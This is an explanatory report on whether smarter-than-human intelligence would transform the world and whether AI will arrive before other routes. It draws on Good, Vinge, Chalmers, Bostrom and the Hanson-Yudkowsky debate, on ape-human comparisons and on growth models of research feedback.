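# Would smarter-than-human intelligence transform the world, and is AI the likeliest way it arrives?

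## What is being claimed, and who first argued it?

Smarter-than-human intelligence is a mind or system that outperforms the best humans across most cognitive work, including science, engineering, planning and persuasion. It could be a computer program, a person with altered genes or an extremely well organised group of people. Its strongest form is superintelligence, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". Since the middle of the twentieth century, mathematicians, philosophers and novelists have argued that the arrival of smarter-than-human intelligence would be among the largest events in history. Writers on the subject today almost always have artificial intelligence (AI) in mind.

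That view joins two claims. The impact claim is that creating a smarter-than-human intelligence would have an impact, good or bad, comparable to or greater than that of the industrial revolution. The AI claim is that such an intelligence is much more likely to come from AI than from brain emulation, genetic enhancement, brain implants and better-organised groups combined. Either claim can be true while the other is false, though people tend to treat them as one.

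Vernor Vinge, a science fiction writer, made the impact claim but not the AI claim in *Technological Singularity* (1993). He compared the coming change to the rise of human life on Earth, but called the amplification of human minds by computers and networks "a much easier road" to superhuman intelligence than pure AI. Conversely, someone could be nearly certain that AI will get there first and still expect the world to change slowly, because factories, clinical trials and courts would still take time. So evidence for one claim, whether a striking new AI result or the historical impact of human brains, does little to support the other.

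### What "smarter" means

Bostrom (2009), in *Superintelligence*, a short essay that predates his book of the same name, uses "intelligence" for the whole range of cognitive capacities, including creativity, social intuition and wisdom as well as book-learning. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. He acknowledges that these definitions rest on the contestable assumptions that intelligence exists and can be compared between very different systems. He also stipulates that only behaviour counts, since a system that produces superintelligent outputs will transform the world whether or not it is conscious.

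Bostrom's book distinguishes three ways a mind can be better than a human one. *Superintelligence 5*, a guide for an online reading group on the book, summarises them.

A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. A copy of a good chemist's mind running a thousand times faster than the original would do a year of thinking in under nine hours, but the chemical reactions in its experiments would still take as long as they do for any other chemist.

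A collective superintelligence is a group of many smaller intellects that work together so well that the group far outperforms any existing mind or organisation in many fields. An example would be a million expert programmers who could split up any project and merge their work without misunderstandings. This form does best on tasks that can be split into parts and done in parallel.

A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot do at all, roughly as humans can do intellectual work that chimpanzees cannot. Chimpanzees cannot do algebra, for example, no matter how much time they have or how many of them work on it.

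The three forms are good at different things, but Bostrom thinks each could eventually build the others, so in the long run all three could do the same tasks. The reading guide raises two doubts about the collective form. A single fast mind could do the parts of a task one after another without the communication a group needs, which suggests that it could do whatever a large group can. And existing collective intelligences, such as companies and governments, are notably slow compared with the people in them.

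Writers disagree about whether speed alone makes a mind smarter. Chalmers treats speed and intelligence as independent, so a mind that only gets faster does not become more intelligent. Vinge called the fast kind "weak superhumanity" and asked whether a thousand years of a dog's thinking, run at high speed, would add up to any human insight. The definition used here is based on performance, so a fast enough human-level mind counts, because it would beat the best humans at most work with a deadline. But it is the weaker case, and claims about unimaginable change depend mostly on the quality of thinking.

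### The five routes

A route is a technical way of producing smarter-than-human intelligence. Artificial intelligence here means software that people design or train to do cognitive work without copying any particular brain. Whole brain emulation means scanning one brain in fine detail and running a computer model that reproduces its workings. Genetic enhancement means selecting or editing embryos so that the children have more of the genetic variants that favour high intelligence. A brain-computer interface is a device that passes signals directly between a brain and a computer, and might one day add machine memory or calculation to a human mind. Organised groups, such as firms, scientific communities and online networks, might become smarter than any person through better institutions and tools, without altering anyone's brain.

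Some authors count emulation as a form of AI. Bostrom's 2009 essay puts it at one end of a range of approaches to artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that matches humans across most cognitive tasks. Chalmers also counts a successful emulation as AI. An author who defines AI this way will report a higher probability for "AI" than one who treats emulation separately, even if both expect the same things to happen.

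### The arithmetic

The two claims meet in one formula. Suppose that some route does eventually succeed. Then:

P(very large impact) = the sum, over all routes, of P(route arrives first) × P(very large impact, given that this route arrives first)

The first factor in each product is the route's first-arrival share, and these shares add up to 1. AI's share of the impact is its own product divided by the sum of all the products. To allow for the chance that no route ever succeeds, we can multiply each product by the probability that some route does. This leaves AI's share unchanged, because the probability cancels out of the fraction.

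Here is an example. Every number in it is invented, and serves only to show how the sum works.

| Route | Arrives first | Very large impact if it does | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| Whole brain emulation | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.04 |
| Genetic enhancement | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| Brain-computer interfaces | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| Organised groups | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| Sum | 1.00 | | 0.65 |

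AI has a 70% probability of arriving first, but it accounts for 0.56 / 0.65, or about 86%, of the impact. The share is 16 points higher than the probability only because enhanced people, implants and groups are assumed to have weaker effects. If every row used 0.80, AI's share would be 70%. Counting emulation as AI raises the share from 86% to 0.60 / 0.65, or about 92%.

The third column counts only what each route does before another route overtakes it. This matters because one route can speed up another. Bostrom argued in The Conversation that enhancing human cognition would bring forward the day when machines overtake people, since smarter humans would make faster progress in computer science. If genetic enhancement arrived first and the enhanced scientists built an AI that remade the economy, the column would not count that change towards genetic enhancement. Including such later effects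 would raise the low entries towards 0.80 and lower AI's share towards its first-arrival share. With either method, AI's share is at least its first-arrival share, as long as no rival route is likelier than AI to have a very large impact once it arrives.

### From Good to Bostrom

The claim that smarter-than-human intelligence would transform the world is about as old as the electronic computer. Alan Turing said in 1951 that once machine thinking had started, it would probably not take long "to outstrip our feeble powers", and that at some stage people should expect the machines to take control, according to a timeline in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012). The timeline credits a 1959 paper by the British statistician I. J. Good with the more specific idea of an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which intelligent systems design better ones, so that capability rises faster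 and faster.

Good (1962) described the steps in a short, lighthearted essay. People would first build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. At many times the expense, they would build one with that of a human baby, and for a small percentage more, one with that of the baby Newton. They would then educate this machine, teach it how it is constructed, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. At that stage, he wrote, there would "unquestionably" be an explosive development in science.

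I. J. Good made the widely quoted version of the argument in his 1965 paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still, leaving human intelligence far behind. The first one would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was docile enough to explain how to keep it under control. In a passage that organism.earth reproduces, Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build one within the twentieth century, and that it would transform society "in an unimaginable way".

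Good's predicted date was wrong. His argument also has a gap, because a machine that can design a better machine sets off an intelligence explosion only if each improvement makes the next one come quickly enough. Good skipped this condition, which growth models make precise, when he wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow. He also didn't compare AI with other routes to smarter-than-human intelligence, so his argument supports the claim that such machines would transform the world but leaves open whether machines would come first.

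In March 1993, at a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center, Vinge presented a paper listing four ways science might produce greater-than-human intelligence. Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. Large networks might wake up together with their users. Interfaces between humans and computers might become so intimate that the users counted as superhuman. Or biology might improve the natural human intellect. The list omits whole brain emulation but includes the other four routes in some form. Vinge saw the number of possible ways as a further reason for confidence, since only one of them has to work.

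Three of his four means depended on computer hardware, which had improved steadily for decades. On that trend he predicted greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. The thirty years ran out in March 2023 with no such intelligence in existence. The abstract of the symposium text, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), predicts only "the technological means" by then, which is harder to judge. His lower bound of 2005 was correct, and his upper bound of 2030 has not yet passed. He was right that software would be tricky and full of false starts, and that hardware would have to come first. He also said that a levelling-off of hardware performance in the early 2000s would count against his prediction, but computing power kept growing well past that point.

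Vinge was less accurate about how smarter-than-human intelligence would arrive. He reasoned that in humans "the hardest development problems have already been solved", so building up from people ought to be easier than building a mind from nothing. He thought that the Internet, as a combined human and machine tool, might bring on the change before anything else did. The Internet grew enormously without becoming a superhuman intelligence, and its largest contribution so far has probably been to AI, as the source of the text on which developers train language models. Vinge did expect progress in AI and in human amplification to feed each other, but he was wrong to expect amplification to lead.

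Chalmers distrusted hardware extrapolation altogether. He wrote in 2010 that the bottleneck was software, and that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. He turned Good's paragraph into separate premises, so that an opponent has to say which one to reject. The premises are that there will be human-level AI before long, by which he meant within centuries, that it will lead to AI+ within decades, and that AI+ will lead to AI++ soon after that. Each premise is qualified by "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision to ban the research. He based the first premise partly on emulation, arguing that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to emulate it, and that the result would be AI. Emulation could support this premise even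 if no one ever builds one, because it shows that human-level AI is possible.

Chalmers also separated the intelligence explosion from a speed explosion, in which machines get faster but not necessarily smarter. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of designers' work, and that the designers are programs running on the computers. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, then six months, then three. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to four years, by which point the number of doublings is infinite. Chalmers noted that physical limits rule out infinite speed, but he saw no reason to think that human thought is anywhere near those limits. He was more cautious about dates than his predecessors. He said he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades, and put its probability before 2100 at over one-half.

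Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon published a short survey of the case for an intelligence explosion in 2012, and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* followed in 2014. Its second chapter covers five paths: artificial intelligence, whole brain emulation, biological cognition, brain-computer interfaces, and networks and organisations. This report's five routes follow that list, but narrow biological cognition to genetics. Bostrom agreed with Vinge that having several paths makes arrival by some path more probable. Unlike Vinge, he thought AI the path most likely to succeed, at least according to a reader's 2020 summary of the book.

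In his own article for The Conversation, he is more guarded, writing that there are several paths, "but we don't know which of them will get there first". Most of those paths, though, are ways to build a machine mind, including borrowing principles from the brain, working from pure mathematics, searching by brute computing force, and emulation. The uncertainty he expresses is therefore largely about which kind of machine will get there first.

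He expects machines to surpass biological brains eventually because the limits of information processing in machines are far higher than those of a biological cortex "however far enhanced". According to the reading guide's summary of the book, digital components are about ten million times faster than neurons and send signals about two million times faster, and a digital mind can be copied at will. These advantages don't mean AI would arrive first. His most useful argument for that is that work on brain emulation would probably contribute to brain-inspired AI before anyone completed even a crude emulation, so progress on one of the alternatives to AI would partly be progress on AI.

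More recent statements of the impact claim tend to skip the comparison. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) starts with AI that can accelerate research and estimates that such AI could drive a century of technological progress in a few years.

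## Why would greater intelligence change the world so much?

The usual argument for the impact claim starts from something that has already happened. One line of apes became better at thinking than its relatives, and its descendants now decide whether those relatives keep their forests. Laid out in steps, the argument is:

1. Humans dominate other animals because of differences in cognition.
2. Human intelligence is not close to any physical or evolutionary maximum.
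3. Science, technology, strategy and persuasion all depend on cognition, so a mind with more of it would be better at them.
4. Therefore a step beyond humans, comparable to the step from apes to humans, would have comparable effects.

Step 4 also assumes, though people seldom say so, that a similar gain can happen again. If humans pulled ahead by crossing a threshold that a species crosses only once, minds could keep improving without another such gain. Much of the disagreement about the argument is over whether this assumption is true.

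### From apes to humans

The human and chimpanzee lineages separated between 5.5 and 6.3 million years ago, according to *Complete sequencing of ape genomes* (Yoo, Rhie and colleagues, 2025). The familiar claim that the two species differ in about 1% of their DNA counts only single-letter differences in stretches that line up. Yoo and colleagues found that between 12.5% and 27.3% of an ape genome does not align one-to-one between species. Those stretches include a lot of repetitive sequence, so we can't infer much about brains from either figure.

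Neuron counts are more useful. The whole-brain figures below come from *Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?*, the human cortex figure from *The uniqueness of the human brain*, and the other cortex figures from *The elephant brain in numbers*.

| Species | Neurons in whole brain (billions) | Neurons in cerebral cortex (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 86 | 16 |
| Chimpanzee | 28 | 8 |
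| Gorilla | 33 | 9 |
| African elephant | about 250 | 5.6 |

An elephant has about three times as many neurons as a person, but nearly all of them are in the cerebellum, which mainly coordinates movement. Humans stand out for their cortex, the outer layer that handles most of language and planning, which has about twice as many neurons as a chimpanzee's. Otherwise the human brain looks like an ordinary primate brain made larger. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* reports that it follows the same scaling rules as other primate brains, and *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution* reports that its cortex has the same layers.

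The comparison between humans and chimpanzees appeals to people who expect large returns from intelligence, because doubling the cortex seems a small change next to the difference between a termite-fishing stick and a space telescope. But neuron counts can't explain that difference on their own. Three studies found that the number of cortical neurons varies by 100% or more among people. In one, the counts ran from 7.2 to 14.4 billion, which puts the lowest below the chimpanzee estimate. Counting methods differ, so this overlap shouldn't be taken literally, but people with few cortical neurons do not have abilities halfway between those of chimpanzees and other humans.

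In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky concludes that most of what distinguishes human intelligence lies in "cognitive algorithms", the way a brain processes information. He reasons that selection can change an organ's size quickly, so if quadrupling an early hominid's brain were enough to make a human, humans would have evolved much sooner. This is hard to reconcile with the view that the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain, although its wiring could differ in ways that cell counts and layers don't show.

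### Was it intelligence or culture?

Some researchers who study human evolution think individual intelligence gets too much credit for human success. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011), in *The cultural niche*, argue that people succeed because they learn from one another, so that knowledge builds up over generations until it exceeds what any one person could invent in a lifetime. They argue against the "cognitive niche" theory of Steven Pinker, John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, in which humans spread across the world because they can reason about cause and effect and so devise tools, traps and poisons suited to each place.

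Their best evidence comes from stranded explorers. Sir John Franklin's Arctic expedition of 1845 was the best-equipped in the history of British polar exploration, with a select crew and three years of food. Ice trapped the ships at King William Island, and everyone died of starvation and scurvy. The Netsilik had lived on that island for almost a thousand years, and their name for its main harbour means "lots of fat". The sailors had the same brains as the Netsilik, but in two years they never learned to live there. Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the island from 1903, learned from the Netsilik how to make skin clothing, hunt seals and manage dog sleds, and brought his crew home alive.

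Knowledge can also disappear while brains stay the same. In the 1820s an epidemic killed many of the older, more knowledgeable members of the Polar Inuit, an isolated group in northwest Greenland. For about forty years the survivors lived without kayaks, bows or fish spears. They remembered that these things had existed, but could not work out how to make them. Their numbers fell until migrants from Baffin Island brought the tools back in about 1862. After that, the population grew again.

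Psychological tests support the same conclusion. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* summarises work in which Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave a large battery of tasks to apes and to children aged two and a half. The children did about as well as chimpanzees on physical problems and far better on social ones. Human adults would easily beat chimpanzees on the physical problems too, but by adulthood they have absorbed years of other people's knowledge.

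In *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, the writer Magnus Vinding (2020) uses this history to challenge the assumption that the gain can happen again. He argues that humans went from zero to one when they acquired symbolic language and cumulative technology, and that nobody can repeat those steps. A smarter mind could improve on current physics, but it could not go from no physics to physics. Vinding also points out that the visible leap came late. Early humans presumably had roughly the same potential to learn mathematics as people today, but mathematics did not exist for most of human history.

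The obvious reply is that culture itself needs a capable brain. In the Franklin and Polar Inuit cases, knowledge varied while brains stayed the same, so they show that knowledge is necessary but not that a capable brain is unnecessary. Psychologists have also kept the culture and changed the brain, by raising chimpanzees in human homes, and none of the animals came close to a child's command of language. Yudkowsky doubts that even chimpanzees that could pass skills directly from brain to brain would understand linear algebra in a million years.

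Research on social learning supports part of this reply. *Representational capacity shapes both the "whether" and "how" of social learning* argues that animals that know too little give one another nothing worth copying, and cites evidence that cumulative culture appears only once individual problem-solving passes certain thresholds. Social learning seems to influence individual problem-solving as well. Forss, Willems and colleagues (2016), in *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species*, compared Sumatran orangutans, which are sociable in the wild, with the more solitary Bornean species, using animals that lived in similar zoo conditions. The Sumatrans were better at solving problems, as one would expect if selection for learning from others also improves learning alone. Migliano and Vinicius (2022), in *The origins of human cumulative culture*, think social structure came first, with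 egalitarian, mobile bands of hunter-gatherers creating the conditions in which teaching and accurate copying evolved.

If brains, culture and social life each improved the others, the question of what percentage of human success is due to intelligence may have no good answer. Boyd and colleagues think the average human is probably smarter than the average chimpanzee at planning and causal reasoning, but they argue that this isn't enough to explain what humans have done.

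If human success came mostly from individual brainpower, a single outstanding mind could change a great deal by itself. If it came mostly from culture, a lone genius cut off from other people's knowledge would be in Franklin's position. Innovation would then depend on how many minds are in contact, how accurately they pass on what they learn and how varied their ideas are, the factors that *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* emphasises. An AI that had learned from most of what people have written would be more like Amundsen than Franklin. Software that can copy itself and share exactly what it learns would also have an advantage in numbers and accuracy, though perhaps not in variety. The cultural explanation is therefore a good reason to doubt that one isolated program could suddenly outdo civilisation, but a much weaker reason to doubt that a large population of digital minds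 would have a very large impact.

It is harder to say whether better sharing of knowledge would bring gains as large as those that came with language. Yudkowsky suggests that humans may be only slightly past the threshold for sharing knowledge, since they can talk but can't transfer whole skills or make thousands of copies of Einstein. He also gives the counterargument that going from no sharing to a little might matter far more than going from a little to nearly perfect sharing. He answers this with the example of the printing press. If nearly all the benefit came from crossing the threshold once, printing should have added little to speech and writing, yet an industrial revolution followed it. The example suggests that large gains can happen more than once, but printing didn't improve anyone's brain, so it supports the cultural explanation at least as much as his own.

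### How much room is there above the human brain?

Bostrom calls humans "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization", in a book passage quoted in Center on Long-Term Risk's *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (2016). He reasons that a species that is slowly getting smarter will start a civilisation soon after it becomes able to, so the first species to do it will probably be only just clever enough.

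Several constraints kept evolved brains small and slow. A baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, and larger heads would have killed more mothers. The brain uses roughly 20% of the body's energy, which human ancestors had to get from food. Neurons fire only about a hundred times a second, so anything a person does in one second can involve at most about a hundred steps in sequence, however many neurons work in parallel. Natural selection also favors intelligence only when it leads to more surviving children, and even a mathematician as brilliant as John von Neumann had only one child.

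Yudkowsky points out that human heads do not seem to be close to the largest size that childbirth allows, because some people with unusually large heads were born without their mothers dying, and Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern humans. So recent selection for bigger brains was probably weak. We can't determine why from head sizes alone. Extra intelligence may have stopped leading to more children, or extra brain tissue may have stopped producing much more intelligence, which would be a sign of diminishing returns for brains of this design.

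His evidence against a ceiling is that brains grew while they were becoming more efficient. A household that already has all the light it wants will use less electricity when it buys better bulbs. Similarly, if early hominids had already been doing all the thinking that was worth doing, better algorithms should have led to smaller brains that needed less food. Instead, brains grew to three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's, which implies that for much of human evolution more thinking was worth the considerable food it required. We can't tell from this how far the returns extend, but birth canals and food supplies don't limit intelligence in general, and a machine would face neither constraint.

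Even if much better minds are possible, they might gain little from their extra intelligence. Vinding illustrates this worry with chess, where the Elo rating system predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings. A beginner might be rated 300. Magnus Carlsen's peak of 2882 is the highest any human has reached, and by the estimates Vinding cites, the best possible player would be rated about 3600. The gap between a beginner and the best human is therefore more than three times the gap between the best human and the best possible player. Computers also took more than four decades to go from beating novices to beating the world champion.

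Chess is a closed game with a ceiling, perfect play, and nobody knows of a similar ceiling in science. Vinding accepts that chess is a limited example. But his own numbers also show how much a small advantage can matter, since a player who is 700 rating points behind wins only about 1.5% of the time. The outcome of a contest depends on the gap between the opponents, so a mind only modestly better than the best human strategist could still win almost every time.

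### What does extra ability do for people?

The Center on Long-Term Risk essay defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. This makes the third step of the argument true by definition, because more intelligence then means more achievement. In *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence*, a reply to that essay, Vinding objects that writers shift from this meaning to a narrower one, the kind of cognitive ability that tests measure. Whether that kind of ability leads to achievement is an empirical question.

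The psychologist Julian Stanley began the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth at Johns Hopkins University in 1971. It is the best-known attempt to find out whether differences in ability still matter among the most able people. Stanley gave 12- and 13-year-olds the SAT, a university entrance test meant for students several years older, and researchers have followed the high scorers into middle age. *Creativity and Occupational Accomplishments Among Intellectually Precocious Youths* (Wai, Lubinski and Benbow, 2005) looked at 1,975 participants, all in the top 1% of ability. Even within that group, higher scores at about 13 predicted more doctorates, more patents and higher incomes twenty years later.

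A later study, *When Lightning Strikes Twice* (Makel, Kell and colleagues, 2016), followed 259 people with even higher scores. A similar programme at Duke University had identified them at around age 12 as having IQs of about 160 or more. By age 40, 37% of them had doctorates, 7.5% had academic tenure and 9% held patents, all far above the rates for American adults generally.

These studies show no sign that extra ability stops helping above some level. But they are observational. Children who enter talent searches tend to have ambitious parents, and a high score can itself bring opportunities. Comparing participants within one programme reduces these problems but doesn't remove them.

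Income has a weaker correlation with test scores. Strenze (2007), in *Intelligence and Socioeconomic Success*, combined studies that tested people when they were young and recorded their income later. The correlation was about 0.2, so scores account for only about 4% of the variation in income. Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), in *The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners*, used the military conscription tests of about 59,000 Swedish men. Ability rose with pay up to around €60,000 a year and then levelled off, and the top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them. But income is an imperfect measure of impact, because inventors and scientists usually keep only a small part of the value they create.

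Whether someone becomes an inventor depends heavily on opportunity. In *Who Becomes an Inventor in America?*, Bell, Chetty and colleagues (2019) linked patent records to tax records and found that children of the richest 1% of parents were about ten times as likely to become inventors as children from families with below-median incomes. Early test scores explained only a small part of that gap. Children who did very well in mathematics at about age eight were more likely to become inventors, but mostly if their families were well off. High ability therefore seems to help people most in technical work, and only when they have the chance to use it.

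Extending these findings to minds beyond the human range is risky, partly because IQ scores only rank people against each other. A score of 130 means that someone did better than about 98% of people, so "an IQ of 1,000" has no clear meaning. Brain size has a correlation of only about 0.3 with test scores, and von Neumann did not need a brain twice the normal size. Yudkowsky takes this as a sign that large gains can come from changes other than size. That is plausible, but everyone in these studies has the same basic kind of brain, so the data can't show what a brain with a different design would achieve. The returns to greater intelligence could be much larger than the human range suggests, or they could flatten out just above it.

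People also depend on existing tools to get results. Vinding imagines everyone waking up tomorrow with an IQ of 200. Cars would be no faster, and no more energy would be available. Many machines already run at 15% to 40% of their maximum possible efficiency, so nobody could double their efficiency more than a couple of times. He is right that the world would look much the same the next morning. His argument is less convincing about the following decades, because much of past progress came from inventing new kinds of things, such as vaccines and computers. Inventions like these aren't bound by the efficiency limits of existing machines. How much slow experiments and slow adoption would hold smarter people back is a separate question.

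### Hanson and Yudkowsky on the lessons of history

In blog posts from late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky drew opposite lessons from history. The posts appear in Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, where "foom" means an AI improving itself very rapidly.

Hanson began with tools that help people make better tools. Sometimes a group of tools improves together in a burst. He thought these bursts usually run out quickly, and that no more than three in history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy. He then imagined a company called UberTool that plans to improve its own tools in secret until it can take over most industries, and asked what would persuade an investor that it had even a tiny chance of succeeding.

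The closest real case Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools, and in 1968 the team showed an audience of computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart was right about where computing was going, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, his team dispersed, and its tools never seemed to make it radically productive. Hanson concluded that tools need thousands of small insights from a large community as well as a few brilliant ones, and he asked why a small team of AIs should do any better. He also thought that newer innovations spread more evenly than older ones, mainly because information had become easier to copy. The first successful form of life left no trace of any rivals, while farming and industry produced much less lopsided results.

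Yudkowsky thought Hanson was using the wrong examples. He wrote that farming "sets too low a standard" and that the proper comparison was with the appearance of animal brains and human brains. He explained Engelbart's failure partly by how quickly a competitor's output improves its own abilities. A better computer mouse helps an engineer work, but it doesn't improve the engineer's brain.

Yudkowsky's 2013 paper applies this to history as a whole. Farming, science and computers all brought large gains, but nobody could use those gains to build larger brains or faster neurons, whereas an AI could use its gains to improve its own equivalents. He adds that evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so intelligence did not become drastically harder to improve along the way. He admits that this argument is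 "incredibly oversimplified". Even if it is correct, it covers only the evolution of intelligence up to human level, and he has to assume that the difficulty does not rise sharply just above that.

Hanson's side has a more recent example than Engelbart. In *When Machines Improve Machines*, an excerpt from one of his books, Vinding quotes the technologist Ramez Naam, who observed in 2010 that Intel designs each generation of chips on computers that its earlier chips made faster. This is a real feedback loop, yet Intel's growth had been slowing. Yudkowsky could again answer that the engineers' brains stayed the same. But that answer applies to every case in recorded history, so no past case can count against his view or confirm it.

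The two men also disagreed about method. Hanson preferred to extrapolate from things people have measured, and regarded talk of better-designed minds as speculation without data. Yudkowsky replied that people who extrapolate this way choose different past events and get different answers. He seems to be right about that, but he also conceded that he didn't have enough data to put numbers on his own predictions.

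Both Hanson and his opponent expected a very large impact. Hanson had modelled an economy in which computers running copies of human minds could do skilled work, and he predicted that it would double in size every month to every year, compared with about every fifteen years at the time. Even doubling every year would be a far greater acceleration than any living person has seen. They disagreed about whether one project could get far ahead of everyone else, and whether better minds would matter more than additional ones.

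## What do models of economic growth say about the size of the change?

Hanson used a growth model to predict an economy that doubles somewhere between every month and every year. Economists have since built several other models, with very different results. Daron Acemoglu expects AI to raise productivity by less than 1% in total over ten years, while in one simulation from 2026, growth becomes infinite within six years. A normal growth rate for the world economy is 3% a year, which doubles output in about 23 years. Writers often call growth "explosive" at 30% a year, which would double output in under three years.

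The models have a lot of machinery in common, so most of the gap comes down to a handful of numbers.

### How research turns into growth

Many of the models contain an ideas production function, an equation that relates research effort to the growth of technology:

g = θ S^λ A^(−β)

Here A is the level of technology, g is its yearly growth rate, S is research effort (for example, the number of researchers), and θ is a constant that sets the scale. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra research effort raises growth at a given moment. If λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate. If λ is below 1, growth less than doubles because researchers partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β = 1, each doubling of technology halves the growth rate that the same number of researchers can produce.

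Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, tried to measure this by dividing the growth rate of productivity by the effective number of researchers, a ratio they called research productivity. In the United States, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s while growth has slipped a little, so research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41. It halves about every 13 years, so the country has to double its research effort that often just to keep growing at the same rate. Research productivity also fell almost everywhere else they looked, including for crop yields, cancer, heart disease and the sales of individual firms, though one of their two measures for cotton was an exception.

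Their most famous case is the computer chip. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Even so, chips have the lowest β in their table. Chip density grew by about 35% a year while research productivity fell by about 7% a year, so β is 7/35, or 0.2. For the whole economy, technology grew by only about 1.5% a year while research productivity fell by about 5%, and β is 3.4. Each doubling of chip density made the next only slightly harder, but chip research got harder quickly because the industry went through so many doublings.

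These estimates assume that λ = 1. More generally, when growth is steady, the ratio λ/β equals the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of research effort, so one can estimate the ratio from history without knowing either exponent.

### When machines supply the research effort

So far S has been a number of people, and better technology doesn't produce more people. Now suppose that AI programs do all the research on AI software, running on a fixed stock of chips, and that A stands for the efficiency of that software. When A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so S doubles too. Replacing S with A in the equation gives:

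g = θ A^(λ−β)

Growth speeds up as technology improves if λ is greater than β, a condition missing from Good's argument. If λ is smaller, growth slows down even though machines keep improving themselves.

If β = 1 and λ = 1.2, each doubling of A takes 13% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes a year, the first ten take about 5.8 years, and infinitely many more fit into the next two years, though in practice some physical limit would intervene. With λ = 0.7 and β still 1, each doubling takes 23% more time than the last, so the tenth takes six and a half years. A λ above 1 is unusual, since researchers would have to make each other more productive, but λ = 0.7 with β = 0.5 would give exactly the same acceleration as the first example. Chalmers's series, in which every doubling takes half as long as the one before, requires λ to exceed β by 1, which amounts to assuming that ideas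 never get harder to find.

On Bloom and colleagues' figures, chips would pass this test easily, but the economy as a whole would fail it. Neither result settles the question for AI, because a chip with twice the transistors doesn't necessarily do twice the research, and the figure for the economy covers everything from haircuts to steel.

Yudkowsky uses the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942, to explain why such thresholds matter. Each neutron led, on average, to 1.0006 new ones, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It was that slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons were released after a delay. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough on their own to reach 1.0006, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed of growth therefore depends on the length of each cycle as well as the multiplier. An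 AI that could improve itself only by way of new chip factories would have a longer cycle than one that could rewrite its own software.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a similar idea. It defines a reproduction number for AI research, a term borrowed from epidemiology, which compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further progress gets harder. Above 1, improvements compound from one development cycle to the next. AI could cross this threshold before anyone notices progress speeding up. Progress could also be very fast below the threshold, because companies keep buying more chips and hiring more people.

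### Bottlenecks

The argument above assumed that AI does all of the research. Suppose instead that a project takes 100 days and AI does 80 days' worth of the work instantly. The other 20 days of work remain, so the project runs only five times faster, however good the AI is. Making 95% of the work instant would raise the limit to 20 times, and 99% would raise it to 100.

Growth models generalise this with an elasticity of substitution, σ, which describes how easily more of one input can make up for a shortage of another. Let X be the automated work and Z everything else, and let both start at 1. A standard formula for output is:

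Y = (0.8 X^ρ + 0.2 Z^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

When σ is below 1, the two kinds of work are complements, meaning a surplus of one can't fully replace the other. As X grows without limit, output approaches a ceiling of 0.2^(1/ρ). The 100-day project corresponds to σ = 0.5.

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Largest possible speed-up when 80% of the work becomes unlimited |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.5 times |
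| 0.5 | 5 times |
| 0.8 | 625 times |
| 1 | No limit |

A modest error in σ can therefore turn a small predicted speed-up into an enormous one. Nobody knows what σ is for AI research. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate how well researchers and computing power for experiments can replace each other, but their results were inconclusive.

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) applies the same reasoning to the whole economy. It draws on William Baumol's observation that sectors with little productivity growth, such as live music, take up a growing share of spending as everything else gets cheaper. The paper argues that growth may depend less on what people do well than on what is "essential and yet hard to improve". Computers, for example, can invert a matrix almost instantly, but so far somebody still has to decide which matrix is worth inverting.

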